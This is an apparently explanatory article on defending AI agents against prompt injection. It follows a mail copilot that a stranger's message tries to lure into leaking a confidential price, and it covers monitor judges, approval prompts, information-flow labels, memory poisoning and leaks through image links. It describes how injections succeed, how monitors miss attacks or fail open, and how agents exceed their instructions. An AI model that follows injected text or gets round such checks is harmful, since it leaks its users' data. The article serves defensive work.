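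Claude Code's judge instead receives the user's messages and the full tool calls, but not the results of earlier tools or the agent's explanations. A mail copilot with this design would therefore send the judge the body of the reply. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because they could lead the judge to a bad decision, for example by including a claim that the user has already approved something similar. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool results made the judge worse at catching excessive initiative. Without the user's messages, the judge missed the smallest share of dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

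In Anthropic's first published evaluation, the judge wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial exfiltration attempts and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. It could make the same error with the pump-parts request, because "Reply to the supplier" authorises a message to the supplier but not the disclosure of the renewal price in it.

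Anthropic later strengthened the judge after tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Across Apollo's artificial attacks, including a set that Anthropic never received, the judge's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic also added a category of "hard denies", actions such as sending secrets outside, which the judge should refuse even if the user requests them. The judge must still recognise these actions, so the defence remains probabilistic.

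When an action is refused, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer route. A false alarm therefore causes little disruption, but a manipulated agent also gets another attempt. To limit such attempts, the program goes back to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

### How people respond to approval prompts

Unlike the other two decision makers, the employee knows what she wanted and can open the supplier's message before she decides. Whether she uses this advantage depends on how many prompts she has already answered.

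Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting work, according to Anthropic. The high approval rate isn't evidence by itself that users are careless, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic changed the text of one prompt during a programming session to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

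Auto mode's judge blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six that the judge had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. This assumes that people would still answer every prompt. They might be more careful if the judge referred only a few doubtful cases to them.

Anthropic has an interest in these results because it was making auto mode the default when it published them. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less reason for caution than programmers whose own files were at risk. In a comparison of real sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged these sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, so auto mode may not have caused the difference.

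People did much better in Yan's study of users from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day, seven of which went beyond its task. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones. They had more information, because Yan described each action in plain language, and more reason to be suspicious, because more than a third of the actions were excessive. Injections from strangers are rare in an ordinary inbox, so the employee's situation is more like that of Anthropic's testers.

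Yan asked another group to set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed most decisions until the assistant tried to act, and participants then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked only about 40 per cent of excessive actions. An "ask" rule gives little protection by itself if the person usually approves.

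Knowing about security risks may not make developers review an agent's actions more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of those who had heard of at least one security incident or worrying practice, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved some actions without close review. The data are self-reported and do not show what caused the difference between those who had heard of incidents or worrying practices and those who had not.

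*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against interpreting repeated approval as a preference, because it may come from fatigue or pressure to finish. A product that infers from the employee's clicks that she trusts outgoing mail could be wrong.

### Which actions deserve a prompt

Confirmation prompts are most useful for actions that are hard to reverse and could do serious damage. Searching the mailbox changes nothing, and the employee can delete a draft, but she can't recall a message sent to an outsider, and it may contain confidential data. Chrome's agent roughly follows this principle. It asks before it opens banking or medical sites from a fixed list and before it signs in with a saved password. It will also "try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages. It can't guarantee a pause because it uses models as well as fixed checks to decide when to ask, and a model can fail to recognise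 a consequential step.

Unclear instructions are another good reason to ask the user. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent of developers wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, and 65 per cent wanted this before changes to critical or security-sensitive code. The supplier's request to write to his colleague is ambiguous, and the employee could settle it in a few seconds.

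The approval prompt must also show the user what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. People had switched on automatic approval in 80 cases, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some cases counted in both groups. Typical prompts showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise found that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line.

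For the pump-parts reply, a useful prompt would show the complete text and every recipient, including Bcc, and mark addresses the employee has never written to. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also indicate whether the user can recover from an action. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review, so giving people something concrete to examine may help.

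A roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) describes a similar gate for agents built in Copilot Studio. The agent's maker can require approval for a particular tool, regardless of the agent's instructions. The user can then approve the call, approve it for the session or deny it. Approval for the session would save the employee several clicks, but if it covers every later use of the mail tool, approving the reply to the supplier could also allow a message to the stranger. Microsoft listed the feature as in development in September 2026.

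### Copilot Studio's external check

External threat detection, the Copilot Studio option that submits tool calls to an outside monitor, is in preview. It works only for agents in which a model chooses the tools, not for older agents that follow fixed conversation paths. A company can build the monitor itself, use Microsoft Defender or choose another security provider. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* and Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* describe two such monitors.

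Each time the orchestrator considers a tool call, it sends the service a request. The original announcement listed the request's contents as the prompt, chat history, proposed call and identifiers. Microsoft's current documentation also lists the outputs of tools the agent has already used, the agent's reason for choosing the tool and any event that started the agent.

In Microsoft's example for developers, a user asks an agent to email a customer. An earlier tool has returned the customer's address, and the model proposes a message to that address with an attacker's address in the Bcc field. The service replies that the orchestrator should block the call because of the Bcc address. The service could detect the stranger in the pump-parts request in the same way, as an additional recipient.

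If the copilot had retrieved the four messages through a tool, the request could also include the outsider's paragraph and the finance note. The service could then look for the renewal price in the body. But a service may not use everything it receives. CrowdStrike analyses only the tool's name and input values. The interface accepts only a decision to allow or block a call, not changes to it. A CrowdStrike rule set to remove confidential text from a message only reports the text and allows the original call.

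The check creates another trust boundary, because it may send the finance note to the security provider. Microsoft warns that the provider may store or process the data in another region and under different policies. According to Microsoft's announcement, customers cannot choose which data to share, so a company that objects has to switch the integration off.

A blocked call also stops the agent. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, alerts about blocked calls appear in the Defender portal only if the organisation has connected Microsoft 365 to Defender, but Defender blocks calls even without that connection. In Microsoft's example, an insider plants instructions in a document. The agent reads a sensitive file that the insider cannot open and tries to email its contents to an outside address, and Defender blocks the email. The example does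 not measure how often Defender detects such calls.

### When the check gives no answer

The outside service has one second to respond. If no answer arrives in that time, a check that fails open lets the action go ahead, and one that fails closed stops it. Microsoft's announcement described a system that failed open, since the agent treated a missing answer as approval.

Administrators can now use the "Set error behavior" setting to choose what happens when a response is late or an error occurs. By default the agent continues, but an administrator can select "Block the query" instead. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about this. A note further down the same page still says that the tool runs if no decision arrives within one second, and the instructions for developers also treat a missing response as approval. CrowdStrike says that Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the administrator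 has configured. The notes are probably left over from the first version, but a company that depends on blocking should test it with a service that deliberately doesn't answer. Palo Alto Networks supplies a test prompt that always leads to a block, but this shows only that a refusal gets through.

The case for failing open is that most unanswered calls have nothing to do with an attack. Suppose the service leaves one call in 1,000 unanswered. If it fails closed, about 1.2 per cent of twelve-call tasks will stop needlessly, and an outage will stop every agent that uses the service. If it fails open and the unanswered calls are random, a service that normally catches 89 per cent of dangerous calls will still catch 88.9 per cent.

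The check may not fail at random, though. If it fails open, an hour's outage leaves every call in that hour unchecked, and an attacker who can slow down or disrupt the service can time this to coincide with an attack. Whether the check fails open or closed should therefore depend on the action. It makes sense to fail closed for outgoing mail, since a wrongly blocked reply can wait but a leaked price can't be taken back, and to fail open for a calendar lookup. Administrators configure Copilot Studio's check for a whole environment, a container for a group of agents, so treating the two actions differently would probably require putting the agents that send mail in their own environment.

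### The delay over twelve calls

Even a check that always answers takes time. If a task needs twelve tool calls, each waiting for the previous result, then the delays add up:

total delay = 12 × time per check.

Copilot Studio's external check has a one-second limit, so twelve checks can delay the work by up to 12 seconds. A service that answers in 0.2 seconds would add 2.4 seconds, which the employee might barely notice. Prompting the employee twelve times would take about 95 seconds, based on Yan's study, in which participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 7.9 seconds each. The wait could be far longer if the employee is in a meeting.

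Claude Code saves time by not sending low-risk calls to the judge, such as reading files and editing files within the project. If only three of the twelve calls needed a check, the maximum delay at one second each would fall from 12 seconds to three. But exempting calls that only read data is risky. In another of Microsoft's scenarios, an email to an invoice mailbox leads an agent to search its knowledge base for unrelated sensitive information, and Defender blocks the search before it runs. A copilot that exempted searches would have to rely on catching the later message.

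Calls that reach Claude Code's judge first go through a quick filter, which gives a single yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's test, it flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless calls. Only flagged calls get a slower review with written reasoning, so a task with twelve harmless calls would need about one slow review on average. The two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless calls. At that rate, about one in 21 such tasks would still have at least one harmless call blocked.

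### Running exactly what was checked

A check is effective only if the action that runs is the one that was checked. Suppose the employee approves the draft to the supplier, and the orchestrator then has the model generate the tool call again before sending it. The new call may have a different body or an additional recipient, but the log will still show her approval. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

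The orchestrator can prevent this version of the problem by finalizing the complete call before the check. It stores the recipients, body and attachments, and calculates a fingerprint from them, a short value that almost certainly changes if any part of the call changes. The mail tool sends the message only if its fingerprint matches the approved one, so if a monitor removes the price from the body, the changed message needs a new decision. The stored call must contain the attachment itself and not a link to a shared file, because someone could replace the file after the employee has read it.

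Approving a command that runs a script also approves whatever the script contains, even if the approval prompt shows only the script's name. Anthropic therefore instructs Claude Code's judge to evaluate the contents of any file that the agent has written and then tries to run.

A fingerprint can't detect changes in the outside world. The logistics colleague might move the delivery to 21 November while the draft waits for approval, and the employee would then send the message she approved, but with the wrong date. Browser agents have a related problem because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites work that found such flaws across ten open-source browser agents.

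*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes combining vulnerable pairs of calls into a single operation, so that nothing can come between them. For example, one tool could look up the supplier's address and send the reply without returning to the model. Together with rewritten prompts and monitoring of the sequence of calls, this reduced the share of agent runs with such a flaw from 12 to 8 per cent on 66 tasks. Combining calls is harder when a person must approve the message in between. The copilot could instead let the approval expire after a few minutes, or check the logistics note again just before sending and, if the date has changed, ask the employee to approve the message again.

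## Tracking where data came from

A fingerprint ensures that the mail tool sends the message the employee approved, but it doesn't record whose text shaped that message or who may read it. With information-flow control, the orchestrator labels each piece of data by origin and sensitivity, copies the labels to everything derived from it, and checks them before a tool runs. A rule based on these labels can therefore stop even a paraphrase of the renewal price, which a search of the message body would miss.

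### Two labels and how they combine

An integrity label records who could have written or influenced a piece of data. The simplest version has two values, trusted and untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, often as a list of permitted readers. Both ideas are much older than language models, and *SPA* (2026) traces the confidentiality label to the Bell–LaPadula model and the integrity label to the Biba model. A file's sensitivity label can supply the confidentiality label, but the orchestrator also has to track the text after it leaves the file.

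Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the standard rule for merged data, which is that the result takes the most restrictive combination of its sources' labels. If one source is untrusted, the result is untrusted. Only people who may read every source may read the result:

readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

The rule also applies to the model's output. Nobody can say exactly which parts of the context the model used, so the output inherits the labels of the whole context.

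Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with a policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two:

- Trusted action: a consequential tool call may run only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it.
- Permitted flow: data may go only to recipients who are allowed to read it.

The trusted-action policy defends against injection, while the permitted-flow policy only limits what an injection can leak. For tools that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues accept a call that satisfies either policy. They assume that the user wanted data sent to a new reader if the decision to send it was made without untrusted data.

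### The labels in the pump-parts request

Suppose the manufacturer treats mail from its own staff as trusted and all other mail as untrusted, and counts each message's sender and recipients as its permitted readers.

| Message | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's question | Untrusted | Employee, supplier |
| Delivery date from logistics | Trusted | Employee, logistics colleague |
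| Highest price from finance | Trusted | Employee, finance colleague |
| Outsider's message | Untrusted | Employee, outsider |

In steps 1 to 3 the context is trusted, because it contains only the employee's request, the system instructions and the tool descriptions. In step 4 the four messages arrive and the context becomes untrusted. The employee is the only person on all four messages' lists of permitted readers, so only she may read the context. The summary and the tool call in step 6 inherit both the untrusted label and the reader restriction. The summary can still appear on her screen in step 7.

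The policy engine blocks the reply just before step 8 because untrusted text influenced the decision to send it and the supplier is not permitted to read the result. It would block a message to the outsider for the same reasons. But the engine can't distinguish the leak from a legitimate reply. It would block the legitimate reply even if the outsider had never written and the finance note didn't exist, because the supplier's own question makes the context untrusted and logistics addressed the delivery date only to the employee.

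Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a similar example with a more welcome result. Alex asks an agent to answer his mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't answer Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the agent could answer him without approval.

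With simple label tracking, the employee would therefore have to approve almost every reply in her mailbox. The main designs avoid some of these approvals by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

### Two models, one of which never reads the mail

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes the earliest of these designs. It uses a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which processes that text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between them.

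In the pump-parts request, the privileged model receives only the employee's instruction and outputs a command to search the mail. The controller stores the four messages in a variable and returns only the variable's name, such as $MAIL. The privileged model then outputs a command to extract a summary and the delivery date from $MAIL. The quarantined model reads the messages, including the outsider's paragraph, and the controller stores its answers as $SUMMARY and $DATE. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display one and send the other to the supplier. The controller fills in the actual text only when it carries out this instruction. In Chrome's User Alignment Critic, by contrast, the planning model reads the untrusted page and the checking model doesn't.

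The privileged model may see the quarantined model's output only if ordinary code can verify it, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories. All other output must be kept from the privileged model, and a single programming mistake that lets raw text through would undo the protection. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it was complicated to build and unpleasant to use.

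It also has a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind found two years later. Suppose the employee had written "reply to whoever asked for the delivery date". The quarantined model would have to find the address in the mail, and the outsider's paragraph could make it return the wrong one. The outsider could therefore change a value that the plan uses, even though he couldn't add a step to the plan.

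### CaMeL: the request as a program

DeepMind's CaMeL closes this gap by tracking individual values. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. For the pump-parts request, the program might be:

```
mails = search_mail("pump parts contract", days=7)
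show(ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", mails))
date = ask_quarantined_model("When will the parts arrive?", mails, output=Date)
send_reply(thread=supplier_thread, body=f"Delivery date: {date}")
```

The interpreter records that `date` comes from `mails` and gives it the corresponding labels. A policy for `send_reply` can then require a trusted recipient. Here the recipient meets that requirement because the employee selected the supplier's thread. An address extracted from the mail would be labelled untrusted, and the interpreter could block the call or ask her whether to proceed.

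The program is complete before any mail arrives, so the mail can't change the plan. This also makes the copilot rigid. If the supplier had asked about packaging too, the program above would leave that question unanswered. The planning model also needs each tool's return format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, had to add descriptions of these formats to get reasonable results, as the original evaluation had done.

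Privacy is an incidental benefit, because the company that runs the planning model never receives the mail, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the employee's own computer.

### FIDES: labels in the planning loop

FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses its next step after each tool result. It hides a result in a variable only if adding the result to the context would make the context's label more restrictive. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the model choose between passing the variable to a tool unread and inspecting it, which makes the context untrusted.

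FIDES can also ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to a fixed type. The type becomes part of the label because it limits how much an attacker can convey. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a date within the next year has 365 possible values, or about 8.5 bits. Free text has no limit. A policy may let an untrusted yes or no influence an action but refuse untrusted text. A wrong date could still get through, as with Meta's split sessions.

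Storing the four messages in variables keeps the context of the pump-parts request trusted in step 4. In step 6, the model decides to write to the supplier without having read any of the messages, and only the date in the body of the reply comes from them. If the company applies the trusted-action policy to the decision and the recipient, the reply goes out in step 8 without approval. If the company also requires permitted flow, the engine holds the reply until someone approves sharing the logistics date with the supplier.

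### Six patterns for restricting an agent

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think a general-purpose agent built on current language models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They propose six ways to build a more limited agent. Most follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

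| Pattern | How it works | Effect on the pump-parts request |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from predefined actions and receives no results | Could open the supplier's thread, but not summarise it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading anything | The outsider can't add a message, but can alter the reply's body |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each message and returns a restricted answer | The outsider's message can falsify only its own answer |
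| Two models | Willison's design | The planning model never reads the mail |
| Code, then execute | CaMeL's design | The same, with a program as the plan |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Helps only if the employee's own request contains an injection |

The entry for "plan, then execute" matters most for a mail copilot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the whole message. A CaMeL-style program has the same weakness. If the quarantined model wrote the full reply to the supplier instead of just a date, the outsider's paragraph could lead it to include the renewal price.

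### Completed tasks and extra cost

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, into which testers plant malicious instructions. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The next table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

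| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Security reduced the average completion rate across the four environments from 84 per cent to 50 per cent with FIDES and to 42 per cent with the ordinary agent. FIDES did better with o1, a reasoning model, partly because o1 handled variables more reliably. Both models are now old, so the reduction might be smaller with a current one.

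CaMeL's developers claim that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. In a later run for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when not under attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw is a competing system, and its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in task completion from designs such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30 per cent.

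The added delay and token use depend heavily on the design. Costa and colleagues had not optimised FIDES, and they note that calls to the quarantined model add delay and tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. It reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version, relative to an undefended agent. The FIDES version called the planning model again at every step with the full history, whereas the CaMeL version called it once. The gap would presumably be smaller for a mail request with three or four tool calls.

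Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair, because real copilots without label tracking ask a person to approve each consequential action. They counted the approvals each agent would need on AgentDojo and also tested Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose model is told the policies and labels. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals over all completed tasks |
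|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary, with label tracking | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

On this measure, label tracking saves work. On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. However, the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading anything untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that a person asked for approval will stop every attack. Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts suggests that this is much too optimistic, but its result is also a reason to ask people less often.

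### Products in 2026

*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that Microsoft had added FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers building agents. By default, the toolkit hides untrusted tool results in variables. Developers mark each tool with the data it accepts, so a mail tool could be set not to run while untrusted text is in the context. They also choose whether a violation blocks the call or leads to an approval prompt.

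GitHub Copilot's command-line version has experimental support too. GitHub's tool server can label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. If the copilot has read both kinds, a policy stops it from posting publicly. The policy thus checks for Willison's lethal trifecta at run time, and the copilot can work freely until all three elements are present. So far the policies cover only some of GitHub's own tools. Microsoft has released an experimental gateway that adds labels for its mail and Teams tools.

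Other researchers have relaxed or extended the designs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the model that reads untrusted text also call tools, because the labels restrict what it can do afterwards. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses tracking to give a content checker every record that may have influenced an outgoing message, so the checker can look for paraphrases of those records. In the pump-parts example, it could compare "just under fifty euros a unit" with the finance note. The tracking is deterministic, but the comparison is not, because the checker works from a prompt.

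### Four premises behind the guarantee

The claim that the outsider's paragraph cannot cause a consequential action rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The labels are correct.
2. The orchestrator tracks every path by which data can influence an action.
3. The user's request is itself trustworthy.
4. The policy permits what the user wants and forbids the rest.

If all four hold, the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection. Each of them can fail, however.

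Mistakes are easiest to make when data is first labeled. If a colleague forwards the outsider's message, the manufacturer's rule labels the text as trusted because it came from inside the company. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but concede that others may have seen it. They also mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted once a classifier finds no injection in it. That would reduce the number of approvals, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier's accuracy.

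Microsoft's May 2026 announcement warned that Agent Framework treats output from unlabelled tools as trusted and public, but Microsoft's documentation gives the default as untrusted and public. The documentation describes this default as failing closed, which is true only for integrity. "Public" is the most permissive confidentiality label, so if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads the finance department's mail, the renewal price could leave through any tool that accepts public data.

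The second premise fails when the orchestrator misses a path, as with GitHub Copilot's unlabelled tools. An action can also reveal information without containing it. Suppose the employee asks the copilot to book a call with the supplier only if his latest offer exceeds the highest acceptable price. The invitation repeats nothing from the finance note, but the supplier could infer from it that his offer was too high. Costa and colleagues exclude such indirect flows from their guarantee, because preventing them would practically mean forbidding any outside message after the copilot has read something secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that this makes the guarantee weakest where data and control are interchangeable, and that leaks through control can be made efficient. The objection has some force for a language model, which receives data and instructions in one stream, though the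 leak from an occasional reply to a supplier would probably be small.

The third premise is false whenever the employee pastes a stranger's text into her request, perhaps to ask what it means. All the designs trust what she types, so the pasted text would have her authority. A copilot could label the text as untrusted if the interface recorded that she had pasted it, but it couldn't do this for an instruction that someone had persuaded her to retype. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, though third parties may have written the descriptions.

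The fourth premise causes the most trouble in practice. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, a burden that CaMeL's developers acknowledge. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that makes users think about policies. Even a sensible policy can let a mistake through. If the planning model reads the trusted finance note and puts the price into the reply because it seems relevant, the trusted-action policy allows the message.

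Policies can also be too strict. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label explosion, in which data picks up so many labels that they no longer distinguish anything. It suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. These labels would be less restrictive, but an estimate can be wrong, so they would provide less of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

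### When the untrusted text has to decide

In some tasks, outside text has to determine the action. One example is the supplier's request to send the date to his colleague. The employee might also forward an invoice to her copilot and ask it to pay the stated amount to the account listed. Costa and colleagues found that more than 40 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo's banking and Slack environments depended on data in this way, compared with 5 per cent of the office tasks. Many banking tasks involved reading a file and following its instructions. FIDES blocked most of these, as its policies required.

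Some of these tasks can still work if the possible actions are known in advance, because the quarantined model can be limited to choosing one from a list, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message. For API documentation and similar material, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature from a known author could justify a more permissive label, though this wouldn't help with a new supplier.

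Prudentia lets the user endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email that lists ten tasks. Endorsing the email takes one prompt, instead of the ten needed to approve each action. But an endorsement covers everything in the text. If the employee endorses the supplier's message so that the copilot can write to his colleague, any other instruction in that message gains the same authority. If the copilot only needs to send one reply, approving just that reply would be safer.

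### Memory that outlives the labels

Suppose the outsider's message also says to copy a certain address on all correspondence about pump parts, and the copilot saves this to memory as a preference. Three weeks later, the employee asks for another reply to the supplier. The saved note enters the context in step 2, before the search has returned any mail. If the note has no label, the orchestrator may well treat it like the employee's own preferences.

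According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES assumes that each run starts afresh, and it erases its labels when the run ends. *MemLineage* proposes attaching the label to the memory entry, so that anything derived from an outside source is still marked with that origin in later sessions. The two systems could run together, with FIDES checking actions and the stored labels showing where data from earlier sessions came from.

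Saving a summary makes matters worse because it can remove the evidence of an injection. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that condenses outside content into a memory may drop both the suspicious wording and the source but keep the part that triggers an action. A note such as "Copy this address on pump-parts mail" looks like an ordinary preference, so an injection classifier would have little to detect. The paper proposes storing the source and change history with each memory and checking them against the specific arguments of a later tool call. The copilot could still use the note to answer a question, but not to authorise a new recipient.

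Strict labels become a burden when a note draws on mixed sources. A copilot that updates its memory after every conversation will soon have notes that draw on dozens of messages, and under the combining rule nearly all of those notes will be untrusted and readable only by the employee. The copilot can still use a note that the employee prefers short answers, because it triggers no action. But it couldn't use a correct note that the supplier's new contact is a certain colleague to address mail until someone confirmed it.

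*PerMIT* (2026) allows an untrusted memory to become trusted only through that confirmation. The system displays the stored text and, if the confirmation succeeds, copies it word for word into a new trusted entry, leaving the original unchanged. The protection then depends entirely on the decision to confirm. If the employee makes that decision, she would have to judge a one-line note about an address weeks after the message it came from, so the prompt should at least name the sender.

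## Controlling what leaves the system

A saved address does no harm until the copilot sends something to it. Label checks can stop a message sent through a tool, but data can also leave when a program displays the copilot's answer or when code the copilot wrote opens a connection.

### The ways out

| Channel | How data leaves | In the pump-parts request |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed answer | Someone other than the user reads it | The employee pastes the summary, with the renewal price, into a shared document |
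| Link | The user clicks, and her browser sends the address to a server | The address contains the price |
| Automatically loaded image | The display requests the image without a click | The image's address contains the price |
| Tool call that writes or sends | The orchestrator passes the data to another system | The reply to the supplier contains the price |
| Network connection from code | A program that the copilot runs contacts a server | A script for charting delivery dates also uploads the finance note |

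Microsoft also describes covert channels, in which an outsider learns something from whether a tool ran. One call might reveal a single bit, and the controls in this section do little to prevent such leaks.

Some data also leaves by design, because the copilot has to send its context to whoever runs the model. Anthropic points out that isolating Claude Code does not change this. A company can control this flow only through its choice of provider and its contract with that provider.

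### Why displaying an answer can send data

A copilot's answer often contains formatting, including links and images. The text holds only an image's address, so the program that displays the answer must request the image from the server at that address. An address can include extra text after the server's name, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses people request.

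If the outsider's paragraph led the model to put the renewal price into an image address, the price would reach the server at that address as soon as the summary appeared on the employee's screen, without her clicking anything. A monitor on tool calls would not run, because the copilot had not called a tool.

Microsoft blocks this channel with fixed rules because it expects some injections to get past its classifiers. It wants a successful injection to do no damage, and compares this with the protections that keep memory errors in ordinary software from becoming break-ins. After Rehberger's report about images, Microsoft looked for variants of the attack and also blocked certain untrusted links.

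A fixed rule works well here because ordinary code decides whether to load an image and can refuse without interpreting the text. The rule also blocks little that users need, since a summary of four emails rarely requires a picture from an unknown server. Microsoft says more generally that it removes unneeded ways of sending data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### Filters on the answer

An output filter checks the content of an answer. The harmful-content filter in Copilot Chat looks for offensive material, and users may be able to switch it off for a conversation. According to Microsoft, the defences against prompt injection stay on. This makes sense because someone may have a good reason to summarise abusive messages, while a price leaked through prompt injection harms the company whatever the user prefers.

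Data loss prevention is more relevant to the price. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot applies data loss prevention policies to its responses. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes similar checks in the business version of Google's Chrome browser. These checks inspect browser agents' data flows and can block transfers of sensitive data to public language models.

Such a filter can miss an encoded price as well as a paraphrased one. If it checks only the visible words, it can also miss a price in an image address. A filter that waits for the complete text could finish after the image request has gone out if the display renders the answer while the model is still writing it.

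OpenAI's Safe Url has the narrower purpose of detecting when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. OpenAI says ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

### Removing and checking links

The simplest rule is to remove every link and image from an answer, but then the user loses the links to the answer's sources. *SafeLinks Protection for Links Generated by M365 Copilot Chat and Office Apps* (Gandhi, 2025) reports that Copilot Chat no longer removes a link if it appears in the grounding data. Instead, Microsoft checks the link when the user clicks it.

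The outsider's message is itself grounding data, but he wrote it before the copilot read the finance note, so a link copied from it unchanged cannot contain the renewal price. This protection depends on an exact match, and Gandhi does not specify how the comparison works. The link could still lead to a page that tries to steal the employee's password. The check at click time is meant to catch such pages, but a reputation-based check may miss a site that nobody has reported yet.

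OpenAI applies a similar idea to addresses that an agent loads automatically. A web crawler with no access to users' conversations keeps an index of public addresses. If the exact address is in the index, the agent can load it. Otherwise, the agent must try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

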